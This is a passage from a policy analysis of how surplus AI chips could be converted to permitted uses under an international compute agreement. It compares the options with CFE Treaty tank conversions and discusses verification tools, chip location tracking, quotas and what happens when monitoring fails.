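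An owner could still use an approved model's answers to train a different model elsewhere, so approval would work best with a record of the data entering and leaving the facility. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that would fingerprint all data passing through a data centre's cables. An auditor could later demand the original data for selected fingerprints and have a secure facility check it. The researchers expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, which suggests the method is practical but still at an early stage.

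Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work on a computer they trusted. This has been difficult because an owner could blame a mismatch on small rounding differences between runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that modern software can reproduce results exactly, without special changes, if the inspector knows all the relevant settings.

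Restricting a surplus chip to approved models would not change the chip, and its owner could load another model within minutes. Cameras, cable records and repeated calculations might reveal the switch, but they could not reverse it or give other governments much time to respond. A government would also have to decide which models were safe enough to approve, including whether any could do useful AI research.

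### Moving chips to science and public services

Governments could instead assign surplus chips to hospitals, universities or weather services. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves room for this because it would not restrict research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as the work did not advance general AI capabilities. Its technical agency could also authorise larger training runs for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

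Moving surplus chips to a different user would give other countries little protection by itself, because a chip at a university is as capable as one at an AI company. For the same reason, NATO refused to exempt the tanks that the Soviet Union had assigned to naval infantry. Chips that are moved should therefore still count toward the country's total.

Scientists could use the surplus chips remotely while the hardware stayed in a monitored facility, because distributing the chips to hundreds of campuses would give inspectors many more places to watch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure processors could issue receipts for the work each chip did, including a statement that a group of chips had done no AI work that month. Such receipts would work well for physics or weather simulations, but the processors are still under development.

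The draft agreement would also let inspectors restrict the numerical precision of calculations. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about one-fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. Restricting a chip to 64-bit work would greatly slow AI training but leave the chip useful for some science. However, the restriction would be reversible if imposed through software, and it would rule out most AI applications in medicine and public services.

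Location tracking is closer to practical use. Software can estimate how far a chip is from a known server by timing the chip's replies. Ansari rates this as near-term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run a system over several years. Such a system would show whether a chip had left its assigned building, but not what it was calculating.

The US Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them.

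At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require certain foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), but it had not yet become law. These measures are meant to stop smuggling, so they could support a conversion programme but would not create one.

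### The case for conversion

Conversion would preserve valuable chips, which could keep serving hospitals, researchers or paying customers. Some of those services may be hard to interrupt safely. Governments would also owe less compensation if owners could keep earning money from their chips.

Allowing conversion could also make an agreement easier to accept, as it may have done for the Soviet Union in 1990. Chip owners and their governments would probably resist less if they could keep using part of the surplus.

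Governments might also find that they had overestimated the danger, or researchers might learn how to train advanced AI safely. Governments could then lift the restrictions on converted chips immediately, whereas replacing destroyed chips could take years. But a government that wanted to break the agreement could return converted chips to prohibited uses just as quickly, so the value of conversion depends heavily on how much warning the other parties would have.

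### Applying the CFE conditions

Under the CFE Treaty, a tank counted as converted only after workers had disabled it. Of the options for existing chips, only cutting the links comes close to meeting this condition, and a workshop could reverse it. Chips with licences, approved models or new users would keep their full capability, so they should count against a country's ceiling like any other permitted chip. If the parties want to allow more of them, they should raise the ceiling openly instead of calling the extra chips eliminated.

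A list of permitted uses for chips would be workable, but it would have to be more specific than the treaty's list for vehicles. An inspector could recognise a bulldozer, but "scientific research" could describe almost any calculation, including AI development. A useful list would name approved models, types of simulation and the facilities where each could run.

A quota on conversions would limit the damage if an owner reversed them. The CFE Treaty's 5.7 percent allowance for tanks would cover 171,000 chips if applied to a ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, these chips could reach the draft's training limit in less than two hours. But the country would already have 3 million permitted chips that it could misuse if it broke the agreement, so the converted chips would add fairly little risk if inspectors watched them just as closely. A quota of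 15 percent, the treaty's figure for armoured vehicles, would be harder to justify because it would cover 450,000 chips.

Reporting on converted tanks ended when the conversion was complete, but a software restriction on chips lasts only while somebody maintains it. Owners would therefore have to keep reporting on the chips and admitting inspectors until the chips were destroyed. The agreement would also need provisions for a government that stopped admitting inspectors, as Russia did in 2007.

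The most useful treaty rule to copy would be the one that required a state to destroy a vehicle if it abandoned the conversion. An agreement could require owners to switch off converted chips as soon as monitoring failed, and to destroy them if inspectors could not restore monitoring within, say, 30 days. Scher and colleagues' draft would require the shutdown but not automatic destruction. A government that had expelled the inspectors would probably ignore both requirements, so the converted chips would be safest in a country that could destroy them without the owner's help.
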